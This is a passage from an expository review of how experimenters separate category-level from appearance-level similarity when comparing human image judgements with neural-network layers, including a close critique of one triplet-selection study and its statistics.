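The simplest high-level measure is a category label. Two images get a similarity of 1 if they share a label and 0 if they don't. This ignores appearance entirely, but it makes a dog as different from a wolf as from a truck. WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of kinds, allows finer distinctions. The Wu–Palmer measure compares how deep two words a and b lie in the hierarchy with the depth of the most specific kind c that includes both:

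similarity(a, b) = 2 × depth(c) / [depth(a) + depth(b)]

If "dog" and "cat" both lay ten levels down and their lines met at level eight, their similarity would be 0.8.

Such measures need checking by hand. In *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, Vera (2026) matched 100 image classes to WordNet automatically and got the wrong sense for 21 of them, including "tiger", which was matched to the sense meaning a fierce person. Correcting the senses didn't change the study's conclusion.

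A network can also become better at sorting images by label without coming closer to people's judgements of similarity. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues built an odd-one-out test whose correct answers came from the broad categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately also did better on this test. But the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and how well networks matched human odd-one-out choices from THINGS was only 0.099.

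To compare what photographs mean, researchers use a language model to convert a caption for each one into a list of numbers, called a text embedding, and then compare the lists. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that caption embeddings matched people's judgements of image similarity better than the features of image networks did. Captions omit most of what a photograph shows, so their embeddings measure meaning better than anything computed from pixels. But captions may still include some details of appearance, such as a red truck or a snowy field.

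Experimenters can also ask people directly, as Kim and colleagues did when they told one group to judge objects by concept. Muttenthaler and colleagues' *Levels* data set instead sorts people's odd-one-out judgements by how broad a distinction each triplet requires. On the broadest distinctions, standard networks matched only 36% to 57% of human choices, where guessing would match a third. Experimenters therefore can't rely on these networks' embeddings alone to measure how people group things into broad categories.

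### Which measure fits which judgement

The best layer for predicting human judgements depends on what people are comparing. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite earlier work in which intermediate layers of small networks best fit judgements of a photograph and its distorted copies. For odd-one-out judgements of different objects, they found that final layers fit best and that architecture made little difference. This is roughly what one would expect if people judge copies by appearance and different objects largely by kind. Two copies of a dog photograph show the same kind of object, so a layer that mostly encodes kind contains little information that distinguishes them.

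Experiments with single networks show a similar pattern. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) used VGG-16 to calculate which distortions of an image should be most and least noticeable. Early layers matched human perception better than later ones, and simple models of early vision did better still. Saini and colleagues tested a small version of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled photographs. Features from the first of its 12 blocks had a rank correlation of 0.784 with human ratings of distortion, compared with 0.742 for the network's output. When they kept only the first-block features that most affected the output, the correlation rose to 0.850, so late layers may help to identify which early features matter.

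Peterson and colleagues found the opposite trend for similarity ratings of different objects. In AlexNet, an older classification network, the fit to these ratings improved with depth up to the last hidden layer, then fell at the class outputs. The output layer apparently removed information that people used, such as differences between members of the same class.

An early layer still isn't a model of early human vision. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 45 networks using nine tests from vision science. In a typical test, one image was plain grey and the other contained a faint patch of stripes. They measured the angle between the two embeddings and checked whether it tracked the contrast at which people start to notice the stripes. No network followed the human curve for detecting faint patterns. On contrast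 masking, where one pattern makes another harder to see, some versions of DINOv2 and of OpenCLIP, which was trained to match photographs to captions, came close to human results. DINOv2 was closest to people overall.

Cai and colleagues suggest that networks have more opportunity to learn masking during training because it is common in natural photographs, while barely visible stripes on plain backgrounds are rare. The result means that two images may look nearly identical to a person but have noticeably different embeddings, or the reverse. This is less of a concern for photographs of dogs and trucks, where the differences are easily visible.

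### Pixel and untrained-network baselines

A model's score for agreement with people is easier to interpret alongside a baseline that can't have learned any concepts, such as raw pixels or an untrained network. An untrained network has random weights, but its layers still combine neighbouring pixels and pool the results, so its embeddings retain some information about colour and layout. Zhang and colleagues found that random networks did little better than older metrics on distorted patches. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) plots an untrained network beside its trained ones on THINGS.

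Vera compared eight trained networks and two baselines, an untrained network and raw pixels, with two sets of human similarity judgements. The judgements came from THINGS and from *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020). For each pair of categories, such as cats and trucks, Vera calculated one distance from the images and another from the human judgements, then took the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

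| Representation | THINGS | Roads and Love |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trained networks | 0.39 to 0.70 | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| Masked autoencoder (MAE) | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Raw pixels | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Untrained network | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The masked autoencoder, which learned by filling in hidden parts of photographs, matched people's judgments only slightly better than raw pixels did on the second data set. The other trained networks did far better than both raw pixels and an untrained network, so most of their agreement with people depended on training. But training can teach a network to recognise textures such as fur as well as objects such as dogs, and a large lead over an untrained network doesn't show which it learned.

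The baselines also vary with the task. On a third data set, which records how people confuse categories when labelling tiny photographs, the untrained network scored 0.53 and raw pixels 0.29, although these figures are imprecise because the comparison used only 45 pairs of categories. On both similarity data sets, the untrained network scored below raw pixels. An untrained network therefore can't serve as a fixed estimate of what low-level similarity contributes.

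Vera is the study's only author and fixed the analysis plans without registering them with an outside body. The study tested only final-layer embeddings and, in this comparison, only one untrained network. Vera acknowledges that the human judgements mix appearance and meaning. The large gap between trained and untrained networks is fairly convincing despite these limits, but an untrained network of a different design might score differently.

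### Does a last layer measure meaning?

Many researchers compute low-level similarity from a network's early layers and high-level similarity from its late ones. *CLIP-MUSED* (2024), a method for working out what people are seeing from their brain activity, uses CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions. It takes low-level features from the first layer of CLIP's image network and gets high-level features by averaging CLIP's last-layer embeddings of the image and the accompanying text.

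A test of whether networks share human concepts arguably assumes the answer if it uses a classifier's last layer to compute high-level similarity. Suppose that layer places lizards near leafy plants because of their texture, as Muttenthaler and colleagues observed in one network. In a triplet with a lizard as the root and a plant and a dog as the candidates, the plant would be labeled the "high-level" match. A second network that relied on texture would also choose the plant, and the experimenter would count this as evidence that it judged by meaning.

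The objection is weaker when people are tested. Their choices need not follow the similarities computed from a model's last layer, so if they do, the layer has captured something people use. This doesn't show that the layer captures meaning, because people and the layer could both be responding to texture.

Labels and human ratings can define high-level similarity without using any network's embeddings. In the lizard triplet, WordNet would make the dog the high-level match, because lizards and dogs are both animals. However, labels aren't fully independent of networks trained on them. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so a classifier trained on ImageNet has been trained to separate many of the same categories. Human ratings avoid that overlap, but people who rate photographs may be influenced by the lizard's colour. An experimenter could instead ask one group to rate the similarity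 of the words "lizard", "plant" and "dog" without pictures, then use those ratings to define high-level similarity when another group or a model compares the photographs.

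## How to choose triplets that separate the two levels

Once an experimenter has a measure for each level, a program can score any triplet on both and keep the triplets for which the two measures give different answers. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues wrote such a program for the match-to-root form of the task. It selects which photographs to show together without altering them.

An experimenter could instead filter out the fine detail that reveals an answer. The brain-imaging study *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models* advises against this because the visual system's nonlinear processing can reintroduce the removed detail. An experimenter can also use a program to generate new images. In *Increasing stimulus similarity drives nonmonotonic representational change in hippocampus*, a program adjusted the pixels of paired images until their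 embeddings in a network's late layers reached a chosen correlation from 0 to 1. But Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues point out that this method didn't distinguish high-level from low-level similarity.

### Two differences for each triplet

The selection program measures similarity by the Pearson correlation between two embeddings, which is their cosine after subtracting each list's own average. It is 1 when the two lists rise and fall together exactly, and about 0 when they are unrelated. For a root and two candidate images, the program computes

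D_high = C_high(root, image 1) − C_high(root, image 2)

D_low = C_low(root, image 1) − C_low(root, image 2)

where C_high is the correlation at a late layer and C_low the correlation at an early one. A positive value means that image 1 is closer to the root at that layer, and a negative value means that image 2 is. The paper calls D a "dissimilarity", but it is really a difference between two similarities.

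Suppose that at the late layer the root's correlation is 0.70 with image 1 and 0.30 with image 2, so D_high is +0.40. At the early layer the correlations are 0.15 and 0.45, so D_low is −0.30. This is a conflict triplet because the root is more similar to image 1 at the late layer but to image 2 at the early layer. Numbers like these could arise if image 1 is the second face and image 2 is the hat.

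Neither difference measures how much the candidates resemble the root. D is zero whether both correlations are 0.80 or both are 0.05. At 0.80 a person chooses between two good matches, but at 0.05 neither image is much like the root, and the person may guess or judge by something that neither layer captures. The average of the two correlations would distinguish these cases, so it is worth recording alongside D.

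### Bins, a coin flip and no repeats

The program computes embeddings at both layers for every photograph in a copyright-free subset of THINGS. For each layer, it correlates the embeddings of every pair of photographs to build a similarity matrix, then calculates the standard deviation, S, of those correlations. S puts the two layers on a common scale, since a difference of 0.30 may be very large at one layer and ordinary at the other.

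Next, the program takes a root and two bin numbers, b_high and b_low. It goes through all pairs of candidate images and looks for those that satisfy

|D_high| = b_high × S_high ± ε

D_low = ± b_low × S_low ± ε

where ε is half the width of a bin. If S_high were 0.20 and S_low 0.15, the conflict triplet above would belong in bin 2 at both levels, because 0.40 is twice 0.20 and 0.30 is twice 0.15. With ε at 0.02, the same bin would accept any triplet whose D_high is between 0.38 and 0.42 in size and whose D_low is between 0.28 and 0.32.

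Bins let the experimenter combine a large difference at one level with a small one at the other, but they don't control the signs of the differences. In unselected triplets, D_high and D_low usually have the same sign. The program therefore chooses the required sign of D_low at random, with equal probability. If this works as intended, about half the triplets will be conflict triplets.

Whether the coin flip balances the set depends on when the program makes it. The published algorithm flips the coin again for every candidate pair and fixes only the size of D_high. A program that followed this literally would reject half of the conflict triplets and half of the others, leaving their proportions unchanged. To balance the set, a program has to fix the sign of D_high, flip the coin once, and then keep searching until it finds a pair with the required D_low. The researchers' program presumably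 did something closer to this, given the low correlation they report.

The last rule is that no image appears twice. This prevents one odd photograph from influencing many trials and people from carrying over a memory of an image from an earlier trial. But it limits a collection of 1,000 photographs to at most 333 triplets, out of about 499 million ways to choose a root and two candidates.

### The extreme types and the 0.13 correlation

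Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues illustrate their set with four extreme types of triplet:

| Late layer | Early layer | What a choice of image 2 could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | No difference | Chance, or a property neither layer captures |
| No difference | Image 2 closer | Low-level similarity |
| Image 2 closer | No difference | High-level similarity |
| Image 2 closer | Image 2 closer | Either or both |

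The middle two rows show whether each kind of similarity matters when the other doesn't distinguish between the options. The set also contains conflict triplets, which are not among the four examples. These show which kind of similarity determines the judgment when the two point to different answers.

The researchers used FC3 of VGG-16 as the late layer and Pool3 as the early layer. Across the triplets they chose, D_high and D_low had a correlation of 0.13, so either difference predicts less than 2% of the variation in the other (0.13² ≈ 0.017). The paper describes the algorithm as effective at reducing the correlation but gives no figure for unselected triplets, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The researchers could have estimated it by measuring the correlation in a random sample of triplets from the same photographs.

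Low correlations can be hard to reach. Groen and colleagues wanted 30 scene categories for which three measures would correlate only weakly: a network's features, the objects in the scene and the actions people could carry out there. Their program drew 10,000 random sets, noted the lowest correlations, and kept drawing until it found a set with lower ones. That set still had correlations of 0.23 to 0.26. In *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model*, Shafer-Skelton, Brady and Serences (2026) tried to separate two descriptions of a scene's three-dimensional layout, choosing from 679,000 photographs, mostly of indoor scenes. Random sets got no lower than about 0.7. They then tested 1,000 possible replacements for each of their 300 images, which brought the correlation down to 0.5. One description summarised the whole image and the other each quarter of it, so some overlap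 was probably unavoidable.

These figures come from comparing whole similarity matrices, so they aren't directly comparable with 0.13. They do suggest that even a large collection of photographs may not separate two closely related measures.

### Adjusting for the overlap afterwards

An experimenter can also use ordinary triplets and try to remove the overlap when analysing the choices. One standard tool is partial correlation, the correlation between two quantities after subtracting from each whatever a third quantity predicts. For quantities x and y and a control z,

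r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Suppose the share of people choosing image 1 correlates at 0.60 with D_high and 0.54 with D_low, and D_high and D_low correlate at 0.90 with each other. After controlling for D_high, the correlation between people's choices and D_low is zero, because 0.60 × 0.90 is 0.54. Low-level similarity predicted the choices only because it was correlated with high-level similarity. After controlling for D_low, the correlation between the choices and D_high is still about 0.31.

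With real data, these correlations are estimates, and a strong overlap makes the adjusted results unstable. When an analyst estimates separate weights for D_high and D_low, their overlap multiplies the variance of each estimate by the variance inflation factor,

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between D_high and D_low. At r = 0.13 the factor is about 1.02, so the overlap costs almost nothing. At r = 0.9 it is about 5.3. Other things being equal, an experimenter would need about 1,550 triplets at r = 0.9 to match the precision of 300 at r = 0.13. This is because most of the evidence about the separate weights comes from the few triplets in which D_high and D_low diverge. At r = 1 there are none, and no amount of data can help.

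More trials can make up for imprecision but not for a poorly measured confound. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths both rose with the temperature. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat only reduced it to 0.33, because the ratings captured the temperature only partly. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times with the rough ratings, they found a spurious link in 92% of the runs.

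Larger samples make these false positives more likely because they make it easier to detect whatever the adjustment failed to remove. In another of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 30,000 cases and equally unreliable measures, the false-positive rate was 76% instead of the intended 5%.

An early layer of a network is probably a rough measure of the low-level similarity that people perceive, much as heat ratings are a rough measure of temperature. An effect of D_high could therefore partly reflect low-level similarity that the layer missed, even after adjusting for D_low or selecting triplets to separate the two levels.

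Selection and adjustment work well together. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues put D_high and D_low into a single analysis of people's choices, and the results of such an analysis are easy to interpret when the two barely overlap. Groen and colleagues also adjusted for the overlap that remained after selection. Their three measures shared 8.4% of the variation they explained in people's judgements, compared with 27.4% in an earlier experiment with 311 scene categories.

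### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Researchers who compare networks on a standard set of images face a version of the same confound, but they can't choose the images, so they have to adjust for it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, explains that similar inputs tend to have similar embeddings in early layers, even when two networks extract different features. Similarity scores can also be too high when features occur together in the images, because the networks may rely on those features to different extents.

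Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which, like representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares two similarity matrices and gives 1 for a perfect match. They took a network trained on ImageNet and made two random versions by adding different noise to every weight. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of the two random networks scored 0.99. The original network and a version trained further on similar photographs scored only 0.95, although they should have had far more in common.

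Their remedy, deconfounded similarity, removes the similarity structure of the inputs from each network's matrix before comparing the two:

K_adjusted = K − αK₀

Here K is the network's similarity matrix, K₀ is the similarity matrix of the raw pixels, and α is the multiplier that minimizes the sum of the squared remainders, K − αK₀. If two photographs have a similarity of 0.8 in the network and 0.5 in pixels, and α is 1.2, the remainder is 0.8 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. After this adjustment, the random pair of networks scored 0.43 and the related pair scored 0.72.

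The adjustment helps mainly in early layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether CKA could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones at each of eight blocks of layers. In the fourth block, the adjusted measure identified every trained pair, while the original identified none or 28%, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. From the fifth block on, the adjusted measure identified almost none. The method assumes that pixel similarity contributes linearly to a network's similarities, which may not hold after many layers of processing. Like any control for pixels, it also does little to remove the effect of similar textures.

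The adjustment also doesn't remove every effect of the inputs on a similarity matrix. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe four artificial neurons that respond to directions on a circle. Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle loses no information, but it can change the similarity of two directions at right angles from 0 to 0.5. The similarity matrix of the inputs stays the same, so subtracting a multiple of it doesn't remove the change.

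### What selection costs

Images that look alike usually show the same kind of thing, so triplets that separate appearance from kind are unusual, and results from them may not apply to ordinary photographs. In Groen and colleagues' data from the earlier experiment with 311 scene categories, the network's features alone accounted for 7.1% of the explained variation in people's judgements. When the researchers analysed the same judgements for only their 30 selected categories, the figure was 28.0%. Restricting the categories had roughly quadrupled the apparent importance of the network's features.

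Selection can also remove information that people normally use. Shafer-Skelton and colleagues point out that patterns of edges help viewers work out how the surfaces of a room are arranged, so a low-level property can be evidence for a high-level one. Complete separation is also impossible, because two greyscale images that matched in every edge and every level of detail, at every position, would be the same image.

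A search for triplets on which two layers disagree will probably also find the network's mistakes, such as placing images of lizards near images of leafy plants. These mistakes may be more common in the selected triplets than in the whole collection because the program searches for rare combinations, so someone should look through the triplets before using them.

Selection may also narrow the range of similarity. An image that is much closer to the root than the other image at the late layer will seldom be much farther from it at the early layer. An experimenter who wants as many conflict triplets as other triplets may therefore have to accept moderate differences, which make the estimates less precise. Halving the spread of D_high quadruples the variance of its estimated weight, the same increase that a correlation of about 0.87 between D_high and D_low would cause. A selected set with a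 correlation of 0.13 but half the usual spread would thus give less precise estimates than ordinary triplets with a correlation of 0.8. Bins help because the experimenter can ask for large differences at both levels and see whether enough triplets exist.

Finally, the independence holds only for the network and layers used to select the triplets. The correlation of 0.13 is between differences computed from FC3 and Pool3 of VGG-16. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues later recomputed D_high and D_low from other layers and from CORnet-S, but they don't report how strongly the new differences were correlated. They acknowledge that selecting with VGG-16 alone is a weakness. Groen and colleagues had a similar problem. They chose categories for which possible actions were only weakly related to the features of a network trained on objects, but the actions were somewhat more closely related to the late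 layers of a network trained on scenes.

Experimenters can easily check for this by computing the correlation with a second network before they show the images to anyone. They also need to test a different network from the one used to select the triplets, because the selection already determines that network's answers. At FC3, VGG-16 will always choose image 1 when D_high is positive and image 2 when it is negative.

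## What people chose when the two levels disagreed

Seventeen people judged the 300 triplets that Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues had selected with VGG-16. On each trial, the root appeared for two seconds, and the participant said whether it showed an indoor or an outdoor scene. The researchers asked this only to make people look properly at the root, and didn't analyse the answers. After a 750-millisecond pause, the two candidates appeared side by side in random order. The participant had 750 milliseconds to pick the one more similar to the root. Anyone who missed the deadline saw a message to respond faster.

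The researchers told participants that an algorithm had determined which candidate was really more similar, and that they would earn $0.50 for each answer that matched the algorithm's on ten randomly drawn trials. The algorithm's answer was the candidate with the higher high-level similarity to the root, as measured by the network's late layer. Participants didn't know this and got no feedback that would let them work it out.

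### Estimating two effects at once

The researchers analysed the choices with a mixed logistic regression, which estimates how the probability p of choosing the left image depends on several quantities together:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + u + b_high D_high + b_low D_low + c D_high D_low

D_high is positive when the left image is closer to the root at the late layer, and D_low is positive when it is closer at the early layer. The left side of the equation is the log-odds, which is 0 when p is 50% and rises as p approaches 100%. The random intercept u is a separate number for each participant that accounts for some people's tendency to press left. The last term allows the effect of one difference to depend on the size of the other.

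Suppose that b_high is 3, b_low is 1 and the other terms are zero, and that three triplets all have a D_high of 0.40. If D_low is 0, the log-odds are 1.2 and 77% of people should choose the left image. That share rises to 82% if D_low is +0.30 and falls to 71% if D_low is −0.30, so low-level similarity affects the choice even when high-level similarity is fixed. The regression could estimate the two effects separately because the selected triplets included enough cases like the last one, where the two levels disagree.

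Each estimate comes with a Z value, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. If an effect were zero, Z would rarely fall outside −2 to 2. A large Z is strong evidence that an effect exists, but a small effect can have a large Z if there are enough trials.

The regression used the size of each difference instead of sorting triplets into "high" and "low" groups. Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* that such groups can mislead. They picked matched sets of 50 from 1,081 recorded words after looking at the results, and could make the same property of a word appear to help or to hinder listeners. When they picked matched sets at random, the comparison often missed real effects. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues chose their triplets before anyone had judged them, so they couldn't have selected triplets to get the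 answer they wanted.

### Both levels predicted the choices

High-level similarity, measured at VGG-16's FC3 layer, and low-level similarity, measured at Pool3, both predicted which image people chose (z = 34.2 and 11.0, respectively). People were most likely to choose an image that was closer to the root at both layers. They chose the image closer at FC3 less often when the other image was closer at Pool3. The paper describes the effects as additive but gives no figure for the interaction term c.

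The paper also doesn't report the slopes or the share of conflict triplets on which people followed high-level similarity. The Z values allow a rough estimate, assuming that all 5,100 choices entered the analysis. A difference of one standard deviation in low-level similarity would move an evenly balanced choice from 50% to just under 60%. The same difference in high-level similarity would move it above 70%. So on a typical conflict triplet, most people probably chose the high-level match, but a substantial minority didn't.

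The researchers repeated the analysis with other layers of VGG-16 and with CORnet-S:

| Late layer and early layer | Z, high-level | Z, low-level |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16: FC3 and Pool3 | 34.2 | 11.0 |
| VGG-16: FC3 and Pool2 | 33.8 | 7.6 |
| VGG-16: FC1 and Conv11 | 28.4 | 9.8 |
| VGG-16: FC1 and Pool3 | 29.7 | 2.8 |
| VGG-16: FC1 and Pool2 | 29.9 | 2.8 |
| CORnet-S: IT and V2 | 28.9 | no detectable effect |

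High-level similarity predicted choices strongly in every row. The low-level effect was less stable, and with some pairs of layers it appeared only at some values of D_high.

### Is the low-level effect really low-level?

Pool3, an early layer, had a Z of 11.0 alongside FC3 but only 2.8 alongside FC1. The people, photographs and choices were identical, so the difference must come from which late layer was used.

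Z probably fell this much because FC1 already contains much of the information that made Pool3 useful. FC3 outputs only one number for each ImageNet class, while FC1 comes two layers earlier and may retain more about how an object looks. *Unpacking similarity effects in visual memory search* gives an example from the sixth layer of AlexNet, which is also its first fully connected layer. Apart from pairs in the same subcategory, the two objects with the most similar responses there were a fish and a bowtie. Imprecision is another possible reason, because overlapping predictors give imprecise estimates and the selection program made Pool3 nearly independent of FC3 but did not control its overlap with FC1. For imprecision alone to cut Z this much, however, the differences computed from Pool3 and FC1 would have to correlate at about 0.97, which is hard to believe for layers so far apart.

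Another possible explanation is that Pool3 predicted choices partly because it picks up differences in kind that FC3 misses. Westfall and Yarkoni discuss this problem under the name "argument for separable constructs". A researcher finds that two measures each predict an outcome while controlling for the other, and concludes that the measures reflect two separate things. When the measures are imperfect, a single cause that each one partly captures can produce the same result. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations of the simpler case, with one predictor and one control, false positives were typically most common when the measures' reliability was between 0.3 and 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nobody knows how reliably FC3 measures the high-level similarity that people perceive.

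The row with Conv11 doesn't show whether low-level features influenced people. The paper treats Conv11 as a low-level layer, but it is the eleventh of 13 convolutional layers, and each of its values depends on a patch covering about a third of the image, which can contain a whole animal. Pool2 better represents the low level because its patches are only 16 pixels wide, and it still had a Z of 7.6 alongside FC3. Fine texture and colour therefore probably did influence people, though the estimated size of that influence depends on which late layer represents the high level.

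A measure of plain pixel similarity would have made it easier to judge whether information about objects explains the effect. If pixel similarity had also predicted choices after controlling for FC1, that explanation would be difficult to defend.

### How CORnet-S can win and lose

According to the paper's abstract, CORnet-S outperforms VGG-16 on high-level similarity and VGG-16 outperforms CORnet-S on low-level similarity. According to the discussion, VGG-16 explains the choices better overall. These claims are compatible because VGG-16 accounted for an influence of both levels and CORnet-S for only one. But it is odd that CORnet-S outperformed VGG-16 on high-level similarity (Z = −23.4), since the high-level effect had a lower Z for CORnet-S (28.9) than for VGG-16 (34.2).

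The researchers probably compared slopes. Suppose two networks order a set of triplets identically, but D_high runs from −0.6 to +0.6 in one and from −0.2 to +0.2 in the other. Both predict people's choices equally well, but the slope is three times as steep for the network with the narrower range, because each unit of D_high corresponds to three times as much change in behaviour. The researchers don't mention putting the two networks' differences on a common scale, so CORnet-S may have "outperformed" VGG-16 largely because its similarities vary less.

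The same thing happened within VGG-16. The paper reports that FC1 outperformed FC3 (Z = −20.0), but FC1's own Z values were all below 30 and FC3's were about 34.

To compare two networks in one regression, the researchers presumably also had to enter every choice twice, once with each network's differences. Both entries record the same decision, so the Z values for the comparison don't have their usual meaning. A clearer comparison would count how many choices each network predicted correctly, using only choices left out of the regression.

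This also affects the comparison with the brain. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues observed that the winners in their behavioural comparisons also had higher neural predictivity, for brain area IT at the high level and V2 at the low level. If the late layers are ranked by their own Z values instead of by slope, the IT correspondence no longer holds, because FC3 comes first in behaviour but is the weakest of the three at predicting IT. The V2 correspondence still holds because CORnet-S had no detectable low-level effect on any scale. They suggest that VGG-16 may predict the influence of low-level features on choices because it better matches V2. They call this speculation, and they recorded no brain activity themselves.

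VGG-16 also had an advantage in the low-level comparison, because the program had selected the triplets to cover a planned range of differences at VGG-16's own layers. CORnet-S's V2 block might have predicted people's choices on triplets selected with CORnet-S. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine every layer of either network, but they point out that several early layers of CORnet-S failed to predict choices while several of VGG-16's succeeded, so the failure wasn't limited to one layer. However, they tested all of those layers on the triplets selected with VGG-16.

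### How the task may have shifted the balance

The weight people give to appearance and meaning varies. In *The contribution of features, shape, and semantics to object similarity*, researchers explicitly asked people to judge visual similarity, and the judgements followed the objects' features and shape but not their meaning. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues asked only which image was "more similar", without saying in what respect.

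The payment may have influenced how people filled that gap, because it rewarded them for guessing what an algorithm would answer. Someone who thinks algorithms compare colours might choose the hat, while someone familiar with image recognition might choose the face. Nobody received feedback, so people couldn't learn from the payment to favour high-level similarity, and it could have shifted the balance either way.

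The indoor-or-outdoor question probably made people more likely to choose by meaning, because they had to classify the root just before comparing it with the candidates. The root had presumably also left the screen when the candidates appeared, so people had to compare from memory, and they may have remembered seeing "a face" better than its exact shading.

The short deadline could have had the opposite effect. Workers on the THINGS task typically took up to three seconds, four times as long as these participants had. *What does perceived similarity measure?*, a comparison of eight similarity tasks with 100 online participants each, found that tasks based on response times mainly captured visual features. Those tasks included finding an image among others and deciding quickly whether two images were the same, so they are only loosely comparable with a choice made under a deadline. According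 to Seitz, Rieskamp and Jarecki, time pressure might lead people judging similarity to attend to fewer features, respond less precisely or compare the features more crudely. Less precise responses would weaken both effects, but attending to fewer features could remove one and leave the other.

Repeating the experiment without payment and with a longer deadline would show how much payment and the deadline affect the results. Until then, the ratio between the two effects describes this task and shouldn't serve as a general estimate of how people weigh appearance against kind.

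### How far to trust the Z values

The regression's random intercepts allow for people who press left unusually often, but not for differences in how much weight people give to appearance. Suppose five participants relied heavily on colour and texture and the other twelve ignored both. The regression would count the five participants' 1,500 choices as 1,500 separate pieces of evidence about people in general, even though they come from only five people. Random slopes, which let the effect vary from person to person, correct for this.

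Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments with 24 people in which the effect being tested didn't exist. Analyses with random slopes gave false positives about 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Without random slopes, the rate was 17% when each person completed four trials per condition and nearly 40% when each completed 16. Barr tested whether an effect differed between two groups of people, which isn't the design here, but the same reasoning applies to any experiment in which each person contributes many trials, and here each person contributed 300.

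*How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* explains that a model with every possible random slope can miss real effects or fail to produce an estimate at all. With 17 participants, it would also be simple to estimate a slope for each person and report how many were above zero. *Increasing stimulus similarity drives nonmonotonic representational change in hippocampus* includes a check of this kind. Thirty people arranged computer-generated images by visual similarity, and all of them tended to place images closer together when the network's similarity was higher.

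The regression also did not account for differences between images. A triplet may attract an unusual answer for reasons that neither layer captures, perhaps because one candidate shows food and the participants are hungry. All 17 people probably saw the same triplets, in which case their answers to any one triplet aren't independent. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) reanalysed brain-imaging experiments that had ignored such differences and found that, in most of them, the original test statistics were 50% to 200% too high. Strictly, results from such an analysis hold only for the exact images used.

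That range gives a rough idea of which results in the triplet experiment are safe. If the Z values were 200% too high, the true values would be a third as large, or 11.4 instead of 34.2 for high-level similarity and 3.7 instead of 11.0 for low-level similarity. Both would still be convincing. The two values of 2.8 would fall below 2 even if they were only 50% too high. The inflation from images may be milder, since Westfall and colleagues found the problem least severe with few participants and many images, and this experiment had 17 people and 300 triplets. However, the missing random slopes could add to the inflation.

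The evidence that high-level similarity influenced people is very strong. The evidence that low-level similarity did too is good when FC3 represents the high level and weak when FC1 does.

### What a model would have to match

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment or a study that reuses its triplets, although the researchers released the code for their selection program. The paper is a short one from a workshop at the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision. It compares only two networks, from 2014 and 2019, both trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It also gives no noise ceiling, so even a complete record of VGG-16's predictions wouldn't show how much of people's predictable behaviour remained unexplained. If everyone saw the same triplets, the researchers could calculate a ceiling from the choices they already have.

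Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues had a reason to expect that people would use both levels. They note that the human brain has direct connections from its earliest visual areas to areas involved in decisions, whereas a typical network bases its output only on its last layers. Their results are compatible with people using these connections, but equally compatible with people relying on a late stage of vision that still carries information about colour and texture, as FC1 apparently does.

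Either way, people's choices reflected more than the high-level similarity computed from FC3, so a model that used only that similarity would fail to match them, as would a model that compared only pixels. For example, in one conflict triplet the left image might be slightly closer to the root in kind (D_high = +0.10) and the right image much closer in appearance (D_low = −0.50). With the invented slopes of 3 and 1, the log-odds of choosing the left image are −0.2, so only 45% of people should choose it, but the high-level model would choose it every time. An experimenter who counted the high-level match as correct would give that model full marks and mark 55% of people wrong. To measure agreement with people on conflict triplets, the experimenter has to score models against people's actual choices.

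## Tests that cross shape or texture with category

An experimenter can use a factorial design instead of searching a photograph collection. This is a grid in which each row is a category, each column is a shape, and every cell is filled with a matching image. A small version needs only four images: a guinea pig (a compact animal), a slug (a long animal), a round squash and a wooden spoon. In this set, knowing that an object is long doesn't help predict whether it is an animal.

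Any image in the grid can be the root of a conflict triplet. If the guinea pig is the root, the slug matches it in category and the squash matches it in shape. In a grid of six categories and nine shapes, each image shares its category with eight others and its shape with five. That gives 40 conflict triplets per root and 2,160 in total from 54 images. Because the triplets reuse those images, one unusual image can affect many trials.

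A grid also takes its definition of high-level similarity from category labels, not from a network's last layer.

### Two grids and two ways of arranging them

Zeman and colleagues tested networks on two sets of greyscale images of objects on plain backgrounds. Set A has 32 images and crosses two categories (animals and everything else) with two shapes (bar-like and blob-like). Set B has 54 images from an earlier brain-imaging study by the neuroscientists Stefania Bracci and Hans Op de Beeck. It crosses nine shapes with six categories: animals, minerals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports equipment and tools.

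"Shape" means something different in each set. In set A, two bar-like objects may have quite different outlines. In set B, objects of the same shape cover roughly the same area of the image, which is closer to low-level similarity.

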